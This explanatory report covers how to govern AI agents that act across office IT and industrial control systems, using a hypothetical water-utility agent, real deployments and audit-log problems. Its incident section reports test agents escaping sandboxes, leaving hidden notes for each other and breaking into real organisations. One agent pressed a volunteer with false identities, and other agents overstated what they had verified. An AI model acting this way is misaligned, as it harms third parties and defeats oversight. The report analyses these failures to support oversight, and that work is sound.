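# Governing AI agents that act across IT, operational technology and industrial control systems

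## What are IT, OT and industrial control systems, and what would one AI agent do across them?

An AI agent is software in which an AI model works towards a goal in several steps, choosing actions and carrying them out through tools. In an office it might answer email or search a database. In a waterworks, power station or factory, the same agent could also read sensors and change the settings of pumps, valves and machines. Governing it means deciding which of these actions it may take, checking them, and keeping a record that people can follow afterwards. This is hard because engineers built office software and plant equipment separately, for different purposes, and the controls on each cover only part of what the agent does. One proposed remedy is a governance layer, which sits between the agent and the systems it uses and checks each action before it takes effect.

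### Three overlapping terms

Information technology (IT), such as email, accounts, ticketing and cloud services, stores and processes business data. Operational technology (OT) consists of programmable systems that monitor or change physical equipment and processes. *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (Stouffer, Pease and colleagues, 2023) gives examples ranging from industrial control and building automation to transport systems and the controllers that unlock doors when staff present their badges. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the guide and began revising it in January 2026 with a *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026).

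An industrial control system (ICS) is the part of OT that directly runs an industrial process: controllers, operator screens and supervisory software. A badge reader in an office lobby, for example, is OT but not ICS. Official documents often list IT, OT and ICS side by side, as NIST's April 2026 *Concept Note* on AI in critical infrastructure does. This is harmless as long as readers don't mistake OT and ICS for two separate networks.

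The boundary that matters in practice is between IT and OT, and it has become less distinct. OT was once isolated, with its own hardware and proprietary protocols. According to NIST, it now increasingly uses the same computers, operating systems and network protocols as an office. But NIST puts the typical life of an OT component at 10 to 15 years, compared with three to five for an IT component, so a new agent may well send commands to a controller installed before large language models existed.

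### Up through the levels of a plant

Engineers commonly use the Purdue model to sort a plant's systems into levels, from field devices at Level 0 to business networks at Levels 4 and 5. The device levels given here follow the version in the December 2025 joint guidance on AI in OT from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Australian Cyber Security Centre.

Level 0 is the equipment in contact with the process, such as a sensor that measures the depth of water in a tank.

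Level 1 holds the local controllers. The usual example is the programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer that repeatedly reads sensors, runs fixed logic and commands equipment. *Execution rules*, documentation from the manufacturer Rockwell Automation, divides each cycle into eight steps. The main ones are scanning inputs, running the program, updating outputs and sleeping until the next cycle is due. If a cycle overruns its allotted time, the controller sets a warning flag and keeps running, but the application no longer runs in real time.

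The program works towards a setpoint, the target value that a controller tries to hold. If the setpoint for a pump is 1,100 revolutions per minute and the sensor shows 1,060, the PLC raises its command to the motor drive, then measures and corrects again on the next cycle. According to NIST, cycle times for such loops range from milliseconds to minutes, depending on the process.

SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) is software at Level 2 that operators use to watch and command many controllers. A SCADA server polls the controllers at set intervals (NIST's examples are 5 and 60 seconds), shows the readings on operators' screens and sends new setpoints when someone wants a change. The PLC still handles second-by-second control.

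Level 3 contains systems that serve the whole site, such as the historian, a database of time-stamped process measurements that engineers use to study trends and plan maintenance. Levels 4 and 5 are the business networks, where a server might manage the maintenance department's tickets.

NIST recommends firewalls that permit traffic only between adjacent levels, so that a Level 4 machine cannot communicate directly with anything at Level 2 or below. Some plants use a stricter device, the unidirectional gateway, whose hardware lets data out but physically cannot send anything back. An agent on the outer side of such a gateway could read the tank level but could not change a setpoint unless someone had deliberately built it a path inwards.

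Hazardous plants, such as chemical works, refineries and nuclear plants, typically also have a safety instrumented system. This is separate equipment, with its own sensors, logic and actuators, that brings a process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a limit. Traditionally it had no connection to the rest of the control system, so a fault in one could not disable the other, but some modern designs let the two communicate. A water utility may rely on something simpler, such as a float switch that cuts power to a pump before a tank overflows.

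### Security and safety

IT security protects the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. Functional safety is the part of protection from physical harm that depends on equipment responding correctly. A safety failure can happen without a security breach, for example when a sensor fails and a dosing pump puts too much chlorine into a town's water.

IT and OT are run differently because they have different aims. An IT department can reboot a misbehaving server, while a plant often has to schedule an outage days or weeks ahead. An IT department can also restrict access as tightly as it likes. NIST wants strict access control in OT too, but never in a way that hampers an operator. For example, a screen that locks after three wrong passwords is good practice in an accounts office but a hazard in a control room during an emergency. In OT, NIST ranks integrity and availability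 above confidentiality, ranks safety above all three, and calls any security measure that impairs safety unacceptable. A check on an AI agent's actions is a security measure, so it has to meet the same standard.

IT and OT also differ greatly in how much delay they can tolerate. IBM's *What is operational technology (OT)?* describes delays of seconds to minutes as acceptable for most IT tasks, but milliseconds as critical in OT. That is true of a turbine but too strict for a water tank that takes hours to fill. NIST's account, in which the acceptable delay depends on the installation, is more useful for deciding what an agent may do.

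### How an AI agent works

Most current agents are built around a large language model (LLM), a model trained on text that produces text in response to a prompt. They also have external tools, outside data sources, a memory and a way of planning, according to *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Cyber Security Centre and agencies from four other countries. The designer gives the agent a goal, such as keeping a server's downtime low, and sets its access privileges and the triggers that start it.

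These parts run in a loop. Anthropic, which develops LLMs, describes the loop's simple form as a program that alternates between calling the model and calling tools. The program, which is ordinary software, first assembles a prompt from the instructions, a list of available tools, the history so far and any data already fetched, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a request to use a tool, with the values to pass to it. The program carries out the request, adds the result to the prompt and calls the model again. The loop ends when the model returns a final answer or the program reaches a limit.

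The model only produces text, and other software turns that text into a command that operates a pump. A governance layer would go between the text and the command.

The prompt also limits the information the model can use. In the factory design described in *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026), every decision starts from a prompt that includes a record of the system's state as the agent perceives it. If that record is out of date, the model bases its decision on plant conditions that have since changed. As Anthropic points out, an agent running in a loop keeps generating data that might matter on the next turn, so the program has to select what to keep in the prompt.

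A PLC also runs in a loop, but its program stays the same from one cycle to the next, and engineers can test in advance how it responds to given inputs. Testing an agent doesn't provide the same assurance. CISA and the Australian Cyber Security Centre explain that LLM developers usually build some randomness into the output, so the same prompt can lead to different responses. The agent's sequence of steps isn't fixed in advance either, because the model picks each step after receiving the result of the previous one.

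Plants have also used machine learning for years, mostly for prediction. A typical model uses vibration readings from a generator to estimate when a part will fail, and a person decides what to do. The joint guidance places such predictive models mainly at Levels 0 to 3, and LLMs at Levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the plant. An agent can combine both kinds of model. *Industrial Agentic AI* (2026) describes a general industrial model that calls specialised models through standard interfaces as a task requires. *From AI-assisted to AI-native Industrial Control* (2026) proposes a more ambitious design, in which the agent generates the control program itself and keeps acquiring skills during operation. An agent that only changes setpoints is much easier to reason about because it does not alter the PLC's program.

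### One agent at a water utility

An imaginary drinking-water utility pumps treated water through a pipeline to a hilltop tank, which supplies the town by gravity. Electricity is a large cost for water utilities. *WaterAdmin* (Wen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) cites a US Environmental Protection Agency estimate that municipal water systems use roughly 30% to 40% of the electricity that municipalities consume. Because the tank stores water, the utility can pump when electricity prices are low and let the tank's level fall when they are high.

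None of this requires an LLM. In *A Robust Predictive Control Method for Pump Scheduling in Water Distribution Networks*, Ürkmez, Kallesøe and colleagues (2025) schedule pumps with a mathematical model of the tank level that allows for errors in the demand forecast. They tested the method on a model of the network in Randers, a Danish town. An LLM adds the ability to use information in ordinary language, such as a notice of a festival or a request from the fire service for higher pressure in one district.

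Even then, Wen and colleagues argue against letting the LLM control pumps directly. It may propose actions that are physically impossible or break operating limits, it tends to produce mediocre solutions to optimisation problems, and it can take too long to respond. In their design, the LLM produces targets, such as expected demand, and a separately trained optimiser sets pump speeds and valve positions. In simulation on a 97-node test network, the version with a six-hour forecast used 0.85 megawatt-hours per hour, against 2.96 for the optimiser alone. However, pressure still fell below the lower limit at a rate of about 15%, and the energy figures did not account for changing prices. The result supports this division of work, but the system is far from ready for a utility to use. Physical trials are also at an early stage. Those in *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (2025) used laboratory-scale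 equipment with slow dynamics, and the paper leaves integration with SCADA to future work.

The agent at the imaginary utility has more freedom than the LLM in Wen and colleagues' design because it chooses a pump setpoint itself. The PLC still does the fast control. The agent runs on a business server at Level 4. Its goal is to keep the tank within a set range at the lowest electricity cost and to report equipment that needs attention. It has access to four systems.

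| System | Where it is | What the agent can do there |
|---|---|---|
| Historian | Level 3 | Read the tank's level and flow |
| Electricity price service | Outside the utility | Fetch hourly prices |
| SCADA | Level 2, through a relay server at Level 3 | Write a pump setpoint; open or close a pipeline valve |
| Maintenance ticketing | Level 4 | Open tickets |

The valve is for isolating a leaking section of pipe. The agent rarely needs to use it, but closing it quickly while water is moving could send a damaging pressure surge along the pipeline.

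On a routine evening, a timer starts the agent at 21:50. The program assembles a prompt that includes a note from the previous night, and the model first requests the tank level and recent flow. The historian returns a level of 3.1 metres. A sensor at Level 0 produced the signal, a PLC read it, the SCADA server collected the reading on its next poll, and the historian stored it. With polling once a minute, the reading may already be a minute old.

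The model then requests electricity prices. This request goes outside the utility's network, and the response shows a lower rate from 22:00. At that hour the model requests raising the pump's setpoint from 1,100 to 1,300 revolutions per minute. The agent's program sends the request to the relay server, which passes it to SCADA, and SCADA writes the new value to the PLC. Within a few cycles the PLC drives the motor faster, and the tank fills over the next hours.

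Half an hour later, the agent queries the historian again. The flow has risen, but less than it usually does at this speed, which might mean the pump is worn or the meter is faulty. The model requests a maintenance ticket, the program files it, and a technician sees it in the morning. This one change of pump speed has involved an outside company and every level from the business network down to the motor.

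This agent is hard to govern for three reasons. First, its records are spread across four systems. The historian holds the measurements, SCADA the setpoint change, the ticketing system the ticket, and the agent's own log the model's requests. An investigator would have to piece the night together from sources that differ in format and perhaps in clock time. Second, nobody can set the agent's combined permissions in one place. It needs a user account for the ticketing system, a key for the price service and, where an old controller has no password protection, only a network connection. Third, some actions leave little time for checks. A ten-second check does no harm on a maintenance ticket but could come too late on a command to stop a pump while pressure is climbing.

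## Where do AI agents already act in critical infrastructure, and what has gone wrong?

Few real agents in plants seem to have as much freedom as the one at the imaginary water utility, which changes a pump's speed without asking anyone. Some only read data and report on it, and others recommend an action to a person. A few can adjust equipment, either alone or after someone approves. The kind of AI also matters. Some products sold as "AI agents" contain a language model, while others are older learned controllers trained to run one process.

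### Agents that read and recommend

Most agents in industry monitor equipment and report what they find to people, according to *Agentic AI in OT* (Krans and Idzikowski, 2026). Krans and Idzikowski work for ACS, a company that builds control systems for manufacturers, and their claim is a judgement rather than a count. They describe an agent that compares a machine's failures with its usage and finds that breakdowns track the number of operating cycles rather than calendar time. The agent suggests a new maintenance schedule, and an operator reviews the evidence and decides. They add that engineers on factory floors are trying out AI tools on their own, often without clear rules from their employers, and a survey of official projects would probably miss those.

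ECNS's *China Energy deploys 100+ AI agents across industrial chain, boosting productivity* (2026) describes one of the larger reported deployments, in which the Chinese state-owned energy group runs more than 100 agents on its own language model, 41 of them in power generation. An executive said daily manual tasks at one large coal-fired power station had fallen by 91.8%. It is hard to tell from these figures what the agents are allowed to do. An agent could save that much work by filling in shift reports or by operating valves, and the two would need very different governance.

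Manufacturers tend to be more specific. In July 2026 the automation company Emerson (2026) announced five agents for Ovation, its control platform for power and water plants. One summarises alarms when hundreds go off at once. Another works out why a start-up sequence has stalled, for example on a steam turbine, and suggests a fix. All five only make recommendations, and Emerson promises that operators will always keep command. The agents are due to arrive in phases, so the product announcement is better evidence of what Emerson expects power companies to accept than of what they already use.

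Advice can still do damage. If a summary of 300 alarms leaves out the one that matters, the operator may fix the wrong problem without realizing it.

### Agents that change equipment

Agents that prepare a change for a person to approve are easier to find in plans than in operating plants. Chemical Processing's *Schneider Electric, NVIDIA and HPE Develop Industrial AI Agents* reports that on 21 October 2026 Schneider Electric, NVIDIA and Hewlett Packard Enterprise announced that they would develop agents to recommend or initiate corrective actions, with staff in control of critical decisions. The existing system, which the Chilean paper producer CMPC has used for three years, monitors the health of control equipment. Aker BP plans to run its Yggdrasil oil and gas fields in the North Sea from an onshore control room. POWER's *No Boots on Deck?* presents the project as a test of AI that supports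 operators while they retain final authority.

Ahmed Wafi, a director at Schneider Electric, recommends in POWER's *Fewer People, Older Assets, Higher Stakes* that companies first have AI give advice that engineers check, then hand over control to it one loop at a time.

The clearest case of AI controlling plant equipment on its own is at the Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Aramco and the Japanese manufacturer Yokogawa have put learned controllers, rather than a language model, in charge of the unit that strips acid gases from natural gas. According to Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco’s Fadhili gas plant*, Yokogawa trained the controllers on a detailed simulator of the plant using reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error against a score. Engineers checked how the controllers handled disturbances, then introduced the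 controllers to one part of the unit at a time. The plant kept its interlocks, the automatic protections that stop equipment in unsafe conditions. In preliminary results, the unit used 10–15% less steam and amine (the liquid that absorbs the gases) and about 5% less electricity.

Those savings are large for a gas plant, but they are weak evidence about the agent at the water utility. A controller like the one at Fadhili has a small, fixed set of outputs, so engineers can limit each one. It cannot call an outside service or open a ticket.

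Outside cloud infrastructure, the language-model agents with the most freedom to send commands to equipment are in laboratories. In August 2026 Anthropic opened a research preview of its Model Hardware Standard, software that lets an agent read from and write to devices such as microscopes, lasers and robotic arms. The software produces a reference file for each device, listing what the agent can measure and adjust and which safety limits apply. At QuEra, a company that builds quantum computers, an agent developed a controller that restores a laser to its exact frequency 99.3% of the time without human help. At the biotechnology company Genentech, researchers had to explain to Anthropic's model, Claude, that errors were caused by foam in the protein samples, not by a software bug. A laboratory might lose some samples to such a mistake, but an agent controlling chemical dosing at a waterworks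 could do more harm if it mistook a physical fault for a software bug.

### An agent that decides when to reboot a process

*Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems* (Le and Stadler, 2026) describes an agent trained to defend a small plant network against an intruder. The agent is a learned controller with no language model. Nobody approves its actions, which include rebooting a running process.

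The plant is a software replica at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, with three supervisory computers, two PLCs and two water tanks. The intruder starts on the business network, breaks into a supervisory computer, learns how it commands the PLCs and then tampers with a tank. The agent can observe these steps only indirectly, through six packet counts it receives every 30 seconds: one for traffic between the parts of the network, one for each supervisory computer's traffic with the business network, and one for each PLC's traffic with the supervisory network. Normal operation also produces packets, so a high count could mean an attack or an engineer's ordinary work.

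The agent then takes one of seven actions. It can do nothing, reset one of the three computers, reset one of the two tank processes, or reset everything. A reset reboots the component, renews its credentials and changes its network address. This shuts the intruder out but can briefly interrupt the plant.

Le and Stadler express the trade-off as a cost, and the agent learns to keep the total as low as possible over 100 periods.

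| Situation or action | Cost |
|---|---|
| Intruder has scanned a supervisory computer | 0.2 per period |
| Intruder has broken into it | 1.5 per period |
| Intruder has learned how it controls the PLCs | 3.5 per period |
| Intruder has tampered with a tank | 10 per period |
| Agent resets a supervisory computer | 2 |
| Agent resets a tank process | 3 |

For comparison, the researchers used a simple rule that multiplies the penalty for each situation by its estimated probability, and resets the component when the result exceeds a threshold based on the penalty for resetting. Tampering with a tank has a penalty of 10, so if the threshold were 3, the rule would reset the tank whenever the estimated chance of tampering exceeded 30%. Just above 30%, about seven in ten resets would interrupt a tank that nobody had touched. That may well be the right choice during an attack, but a plant manager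 would want to know beforehand.

The best of the trained agents estimates its probabilities with a particle filter, which keeps 500 guesses about the state of the whole network. Each period, the filter projects every guess forward using a model of how the intruder behaves and what resets do, then gives more weight to the guesses that best fit the new packet counts. It combines the guesses into probabilities for each component, such as a 40% chance that the intruder controls a particular computer. A neural network uses these probabilities to choose the action.

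Le and Stadler trained the agent in a simulator, using five million simulated periods in each run. To give the simulator realistic packet counts, they attacked the replica for 14 days and recorded 40,000 periods. They wanted to model how traffic depends on the full state of the network and on the agent's own action, but that would have taken about 100 million measurements, so they modeled it as depending only on what the intruder was doing. The simulator therefore leaves out any change in traffic that the agent's own resets cause.

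Le and Stadler then tested the agent on the replica against three types of intruder. One takes the shortest route to a tank, another explores first, and the third avoids components that the agent has recently reset. Against all three, the agent performed nearly as well as an idealised agent that can observe everything. It also beat two agents that worked directly from recent packet counts, and it beat the simple threshold rule in simulation. It performed worse on the replica than in the simulator, as they had expected. A real plant would differ from the simulator in more ways than the replica does, so the gap could easily grow.

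The comparison with the idealised agent is less impressive than it sounds. *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure* (Pogorelec, 2026) points out that the filter needs a description of the attacker's behaviour, which a real defender would not have. Le and Stadler did not study whether their model works for other attacks or networks.

They also left operational safety for future work, which is the biggest gap for governance. Their model assigns a tank reset a cost of 3 whether the tank is idle or about to overflow, and the agent receives no water levels. Before allowing a reset, a governance layer would have to fetch process measurements that the agent did not use in its decision.

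### Agents that build the control system

*AI-Native Industrial Control Systems* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, November 2026), from Pengcheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, proposes a much larger role for agents. Engineers normally choose a controller, write its program and install it. Under the proposal, language-model agents would do most of this work, within limits on resources and permissions that people configure.

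A system-level agent receives the task and coordinates device-level agents, each responsible for a kind of equipment such as a robot or a camera. Together they work out what the task requires, write the program, test it, prepare the computer that will run it and install it. The program then runs the equipment by fixed rules. It may still use AI for jobs such as image recognition, but the rules set how long to wait for an answer and what to do if none comes. When the task changes, the agents revise the program and repeat the checks. Like Wen and colleagues' design for water networks, this design keeps the language model out of second-by-second control.

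Liu and colleagues tried the design on a small sorting station with a conveyor, a robot arm, a camera and two sensors. In the first trial, two agents wrote a program that placed blocks in storage locations one after another. In the second, a camera agent joined them, and the new program sorted objects by colour or shape. After a further revision, the robot picked up cubes and let everything else pass. All three programs worked, but the evidence consists of logs, task records and video frames from one workstation, with no success rates over many runs. It shows that the approach is possible but gives little indication of how reliable it is.

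The paper reports two problems. The coordinating agent was instructed to leave robot operations to the robot agent, but it wrote the motion code itself until it was explicitly reminded to delegate. In the second trial, the robot agent had not received the robot's identity from the system configuration, so it chose a local identifier. With only one robot on the bench, this caused no reported harm. In a pumping station with four identical pumps, a similar mix-up could send a command to the wrong pump.

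The coordinating agent was also weak at diagnosis. When replies from the sensor module arrived corrupted, it identified the communication settings as the likely cause. It inspected the raw data only after an outside prompt, and then found that its own program was reading five bytes of a six-byte reply.

The agents also overstated what they had verified. One deployment report concluded that the program would not miss a sensor signal during image recognition, because the program had already sent the conveyor's stop command. But a conveyor takes time to stop, and a sensor might change in the meantime. Inspecting the program could confirm the order of the commands but not how the belt would behave. A governance layer that accepted the agent's report as proof would have approved this program.

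### What has gone wrong

There appears to be no public report of an operator's own AI agent disrupting a physical process. This is only mildly reassuring, because few agents have been in a position to do so, and a company that traced a short outage to its agent would have little reason to publicise it. People, however, have caused serious disruption. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* reports that attackers disrupted water and wastewater utilities in at least seven US states over about six months of 2026, though nobody has publicly attributed these incidents to AI.

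Plant operators cannot assume that AI models are unable to operate their equipment. In October 2026, the consultancy Booz Allen found in an isolated laboratory that current models could operate industrial equipment they had no prior information about (reported in Townsend, 2026, *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*).

The best-documented failures happened at AI companies, where agents got out of test environments and into other organisations' computers. The most serious began at OpenAI in May 2026. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents that should have worked separately and offline began leaving notes for one another in a shared software store, which they also used to reach the internet. In July, agents stuck on difficult security exercises looked for answers elsewhere, breaking into Hugging Face, a platform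 that hosts AI models and data, and then into part of OpenAI's own research network.

No person told the agents to break in. The tests ran with reduced safeguards, and the agents rarely gave up, even on exercises that may have had no solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 exercises, and 93% of the exercises discussed in the agents' notes came from those 198. Most of the agents already had the right answer but continued because a public description of the exercises had led them to expect a check on how they had found it. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the break-in did not improve their scores.

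OpenAI was slow to understand what was happening. One internal team noticed some of the activity in late May, but the leaders who responded to an outage of the software store in early July did not know what it meant. The company rebuilt the store on 8 July, and the agents had their message board running again the same day. The alert that led to a full investigation came on 19 July.

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found six in which Claude had broken into real systems at three organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives a different cause. The prompt described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, so Claude attacked real systems while looking for fictional targets.

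The three models responded differently to signs that the targets were real. The oldest carried on even after identifying a real company in its written reasoning. The second noted that its plan would be a real attack if this were the real internet, then wrongly concluded that it was still in a simulation, while the newest stopped. Anthropic warns against drawing strong conclusions from three cases, and regards them as closer to an operational failure than to a model with bad aims. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact had noticed the intrusion.

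Anthropic had run these tests with an outside company, Irregular, which also worked for its competitors. Meta said that a misconfiguration in Irregular's testing had let one of its models onto the internet (Los Angeles Times, *Meta says its AI model hacked another company*, 2026). In September Google disclosed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies during tests (Sabin, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, 2026). OpenAI had a similar case. Irregular has since said that the breaches involving all four AI companies were one issue, and *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) argues that the main problem was therefore supplier management. That is fair for Irregular's tests, but it does not explain the Hugging Face break-in, where OpenAI's agents got around barriers that were in place.

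The UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards, so misconfiguration was not to blame there either. Its agents took unauthorised action in 10 of 122 runs, which fits US agencies' later definition of a control incident, according to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*. One agent used false identities to press a volunteer to accept malicious code. The volunteer refused, and investigators found no resulting harm. *OpenAI’s systems meddled with US government sites after going rogue*, by Conger, Swanson and Kang, reports that OpenAI's continuing review has uncovered a June breach of an Australian public health website and at least six other attempted breaches.

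In the trade magazine POWER, Leo Simonovich, who heads industrial security at Siemens Energy, urges infrastructure operators to treat the escapes at OpenAI and Anthropic as near-misses. The comparison is limited because those agents were instructed to break into computers and ran with reduced safeguards, unlike an agent that schedules pumps.

Anthropic's case has a close industrial counterpart, however. Krans and Idzikowski sensibly recommend trying out agents on a simulated copy of the plant first. But suppose an engineer at the water utility connects the agent to the live SCADA server by mistake, while its prompt still describes a simulation. The agent might close the pipeline valve at full flow to see what happens, and its log would record this as a harmless experiment. An accurate prompt would help, but the utility would also need something outside the model that could stop the command,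 such as a firewall between the test agent and the live server.

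## Why is it hard to reconstruct what the agent did?

Suppose water pressure in the town drops and the utility wants to know whether its agent was responsible. An investigator would have to establish which command changed the pump, where the command came from and what the pump did next. Seven kinds of record might help, but they have different purposes, from debugging software to planning maintenance, and few were designed with AI agents in mind.

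### What each record contains

The details vary from plant to plant, but this is a typical arrangement.

| Record | Contents | Clock and sampling | Identity shown | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's trace | Model calls and tool requests, as structured text | Agent's server, often in UTC | Agent, version and session | Utility decides |
| Price service's log | Requests for prices | Provider's clock | Utility's access key | Provider decides |
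| IT security logs | Logins, connections, programs started | Each server's clock | Account and network address | Often months |
| SCADA events | Setpoint changes and alarms | SCADA server, often in local time | Account or workstation | Often months |
| Historian | Values such as level, flow and setpoint | Samples every second, minute or longer | None | Often years |
| Network capture | Every message on one part of the network | Capture device's clock | Network addresses | Often days |
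| PLC | Current values, perhaps a short list of faults | Its own clock, if it has one | Often none | Until new data replaces the old |

An investigator would naturally start with the agent's trace, a step-by-step record of its calls to the model and to tools. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, publishes common names for the fields in such records. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* covers the agent's identifier, name and version, and a conversation identifier. For a single tool call, its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* recommends recording the tool's name and a call identifier, but makes the arguments and the result optional because they may contain sensitive information. A trace with the default settings could therefore show that the agent used its tool for changing pump speed without showing the speed.

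IT security logs can have a similar gap. A firewall log may show when the agent's server connected to the relay server, but not what it sent. *ProvICS* (Shibbir and Tosh, 2026) reports this problem in an earlier industrial dataset, which recorded who had connected to what but largely missed the movement of data.

SCADA events are more informative when the system follows a good audit model, such as the one in OPC UA, a widely used standard for exchanging data between industrial systems. When a client writes a new value, the server generates an audit event that names the variable, the user and the session, according to the OPC Foundation's *9.5 AuditEventType*. Under the OPC Foundation's *6.5 Auditing*, the software can keep the entry in a file, publish it to other systems or do both, so an investigator may have to find out where it went. According to an older version of the standard, not all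 servers support auditing. If the agent shares an account with three engineers, an investigator can't tell from the event which of the four made the change.

A historian stores values rather than commands, so it can show that a setpoint fell from 1,300 to 1,100 revolutions per minute, but not who or what lowered it. The sampling interval depends on the plant. At Fermilab, a US particle physics laboratory, the historian for a cryogenic system typically stores data every second, according to *Cryogenics and purification systems of the ICARUS T600 detector installation at Fermilab* (2025). For a water tank that takes hours to fill, one sample a minute might seem enough.

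Network captures are the most complete record of traffic to the controller, but also the largest. In Shibbir and Tosh's test network, which had a single PLC, 48 hours of normal operation produced more than 11 million packets of Modbus, a simple protocol that many controllers use. A decoded Modbus message gives the type of command, a register address and a value, but no user name. The investigator would also need the plant's documentation to learn that, say, register 21 holds the speed of pump 2.

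The PLC itself may record very little. Shibbir and Tosh obtained detailed logs by configuring audit rules on a Raspberry Pi, a small general-purpose computer running PLC software. A sealed commercial controller from 2012 may offer nothing comparable. Yet a PLC often acts without an outside command. The Fermilab PLCs normally run the cryogenic equipment without any input from SCADA, so an investigator who finds a change in a motor's speed cannot assume that anyone sent a command.

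### A change that seems to come before its command

At the imaginary utility, the cheap night rate for electricity ends at 09:00 local time, and the agent lowers the pump's setpoint from 1,300 to 1,100. Its trace shows the write at 14:03:10 UTC. The SCADA event list shows the change at 09:02:05 local time (five hours behind UTC), which is 14:02:05 UTC, 65 seconds before the agent apparently sent the command.

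When two records give different times for the same change, one of the clocks may be wrong, or an operator may have made the change by hand a minute before the agent's command, which then changed nothing. The two times could also refer to different moments. A program that writes its trace entry when a tool call finishes will show a later time than one that writes it at the start. OPC UA records both the time of the user's action and the time the server recorded it, as the OPC Foundation's *6.4.3 AuditEventType* specifies.

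OPC UA sets an event's time as close to the source as possible, often on the device itself, and forbids intermediate servers from changing it, according to the OPC Foundation's *6.4 ObjectTypes used as EventTypes*. This preserves the original evidence, including any error in the device's clock.

This historian cannot independently confirm the order of events, because it takes both its values and their times from the SCADA server. It stores the setpoint once a minute, and its samples show 1,300 at 14:02:00 UTC and 1,100 at 14:03:00. Like the SCADA list, these samples suggest that the setpoint changed before the agent's write. But if the server's clock is slow, the historian's times are slow by the same amount, so the two records could agree even if the agent wrote first.

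Suppose an engineer then compares the SCADA server with a reliable clock and finds it 70 seconds slow. If it was equally slow that morning, the change happened at 14:03:15, five seconds after the agent's write, which is plausible. But an operator then remembers also entering 1,100, at "about three minutes past nine", and SCADA shows only one change, under a shared account. The corrected historian samples, at 14:03:10 and 14:04:10, show that the setpoint fell during that minute but not whether the agent or the operator lowered it first.

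### Identifiers, clocks and schemas

The most direct remedy is a shared action identifier. The agent's program would create a unique identifier for each action and send it with the command, and each system would copy it into its own record. An investigator could then match the SCADA event to the agent's request even if the clocks differed by an hour. OPC UA audit events already have a field for an entry identifier from the client, and a developer could fill it with the call identifier that OpenTelemetry recommends. A Modbus write has no field for an identifier, so investigators could trace it only as far as the last system before the old controller. The operator's manual change would have no agent identifier, but this would be useful evidence that the agent didn't make the change only if the agent had no other route to the pump.

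Synchronised clocks would have removed the 65-second puzzle. All the components in Shibbir and Tosh's test network set their clocks to UTC using the standard Network Time Protocol. But even with good clocks, investigators cannot recover what happened between two historian samples, and the order of events does not establish their cause. For example, flow through the pipeline might fall just after the agent's command because someone closed a valve elsewhere.

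A common event schema would give the user, time, value and unit the same names in every record, so that one search could cover all of them, but it would not recover a pump speed that nobody logged. There is also no finished schema to adopt. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that OpenTelemetry moved its AI conventions to a separate repository in June 2026, and that they were still in development, with no official release, on 21 August. Honeycomb, which sells monitoring software, already explains to customers how to rename fields from agents whose records do not fit the conventions. As TinyFish's *the otel genai spec has an implicit reader* points out, the conventions identify the software that ran but not who authorised it to act, a gap that matters to an auditor.

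Shibbir and Tosh's results suggest that combining records is still worthwhile. They staged 32 attack events on their network, in which a real controller ran a simulated chemical reactor. Detection software trained on normal operation checked each minute of data for anomalies. It caught 24 of the events using audit records from the two computers, 22 using Modbus traffic, and 17 using measurements of the process. When they added the three anomaly scores, it caught all 32, but it also raised a false alarm in 1.4% of normal minutes, or roughly 20 minutes a day. A stricter way of combining the records caught 29.

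The physical measurements by themselves missed almost half of the attack events, which is a good reason not to rely on the historian alone. However, the researchers were detecting attacks, which is a different task from explaining an agent's action, and they had designed their records to fit together. A utility with a mix of old and new equipment would find it harder to combine its records.

### Intended, sent, accepted, responded

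The statement "the agent slowed the pump" contains four claims: that the agent intended the change (in the limited sense that its model produced a request for it), that the agent's program sent the command, that the controller accepted it, and that the process responded.

The model requests a change, the program sends it, the PLC stores it, and the PLC uses it. These are four separate events, and each can happen without the next. The model may request a change that the program never sends because the connection has failed. The program may send a command that the PLC rejects. The PLC may store the new setpoint but not use it, because an operator has switched the pump to manual. A log that records all four as "success" can be badly misleading, especially if "success" means only that the relay server received the request.

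*PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) separates these claims. It tests whether an attacking AI agent that can already reach a controller over the network can push a simulated process into a harmful state and hold it there. Its scoring method is just as useful to an operator who wants to know what its own agent did.

The researchers used four commercial PLCs, each connected in turn to four simulated processes. They tested five models three times on every combination, which makes 240 runs. To score a run, they combined four records, each with a fixed role:

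- The log of the runner, the program that carries out the model's requests, shows which tool ran, with what input and at which step.
- A capture of network traffic, made outside the agent's reach, shows what arrived at the PLC and how the PLC replied.
- A list of controller objects that the process actually uses, drawn up in advance and hidden from the agent, shows whether a write went anywhere relevant.
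- The process simulator's own log, with ten samples a second, shows what happened physically.

Software then applies fixed rules to these records, so the same records always produce the same result and no person or language model has to interpret the run.

| Stage reached | Runs out of 240 |
|---|---|
| Agent found the PLC's service | 191 |
| Agent read valid data from the PLC | 142 |
| PLC accepted a write | 141 |
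| Accepted write reached an object linked to the process | 137 |
| Process stayed in a warning condition for 5 seconds | 115 |
| Process met the full objective for 30 seconds | 75 |

Counting accepted writes as successes would have given a total of 141, nearly twice the true number. In 62 runs, the agent made a write that was linked to the process but did not achieve the sustained physical objective. Zhou and colleagues explain that control logic may overwrite the value, or the change may be too small to keep the process in the state the agent is aiming for.

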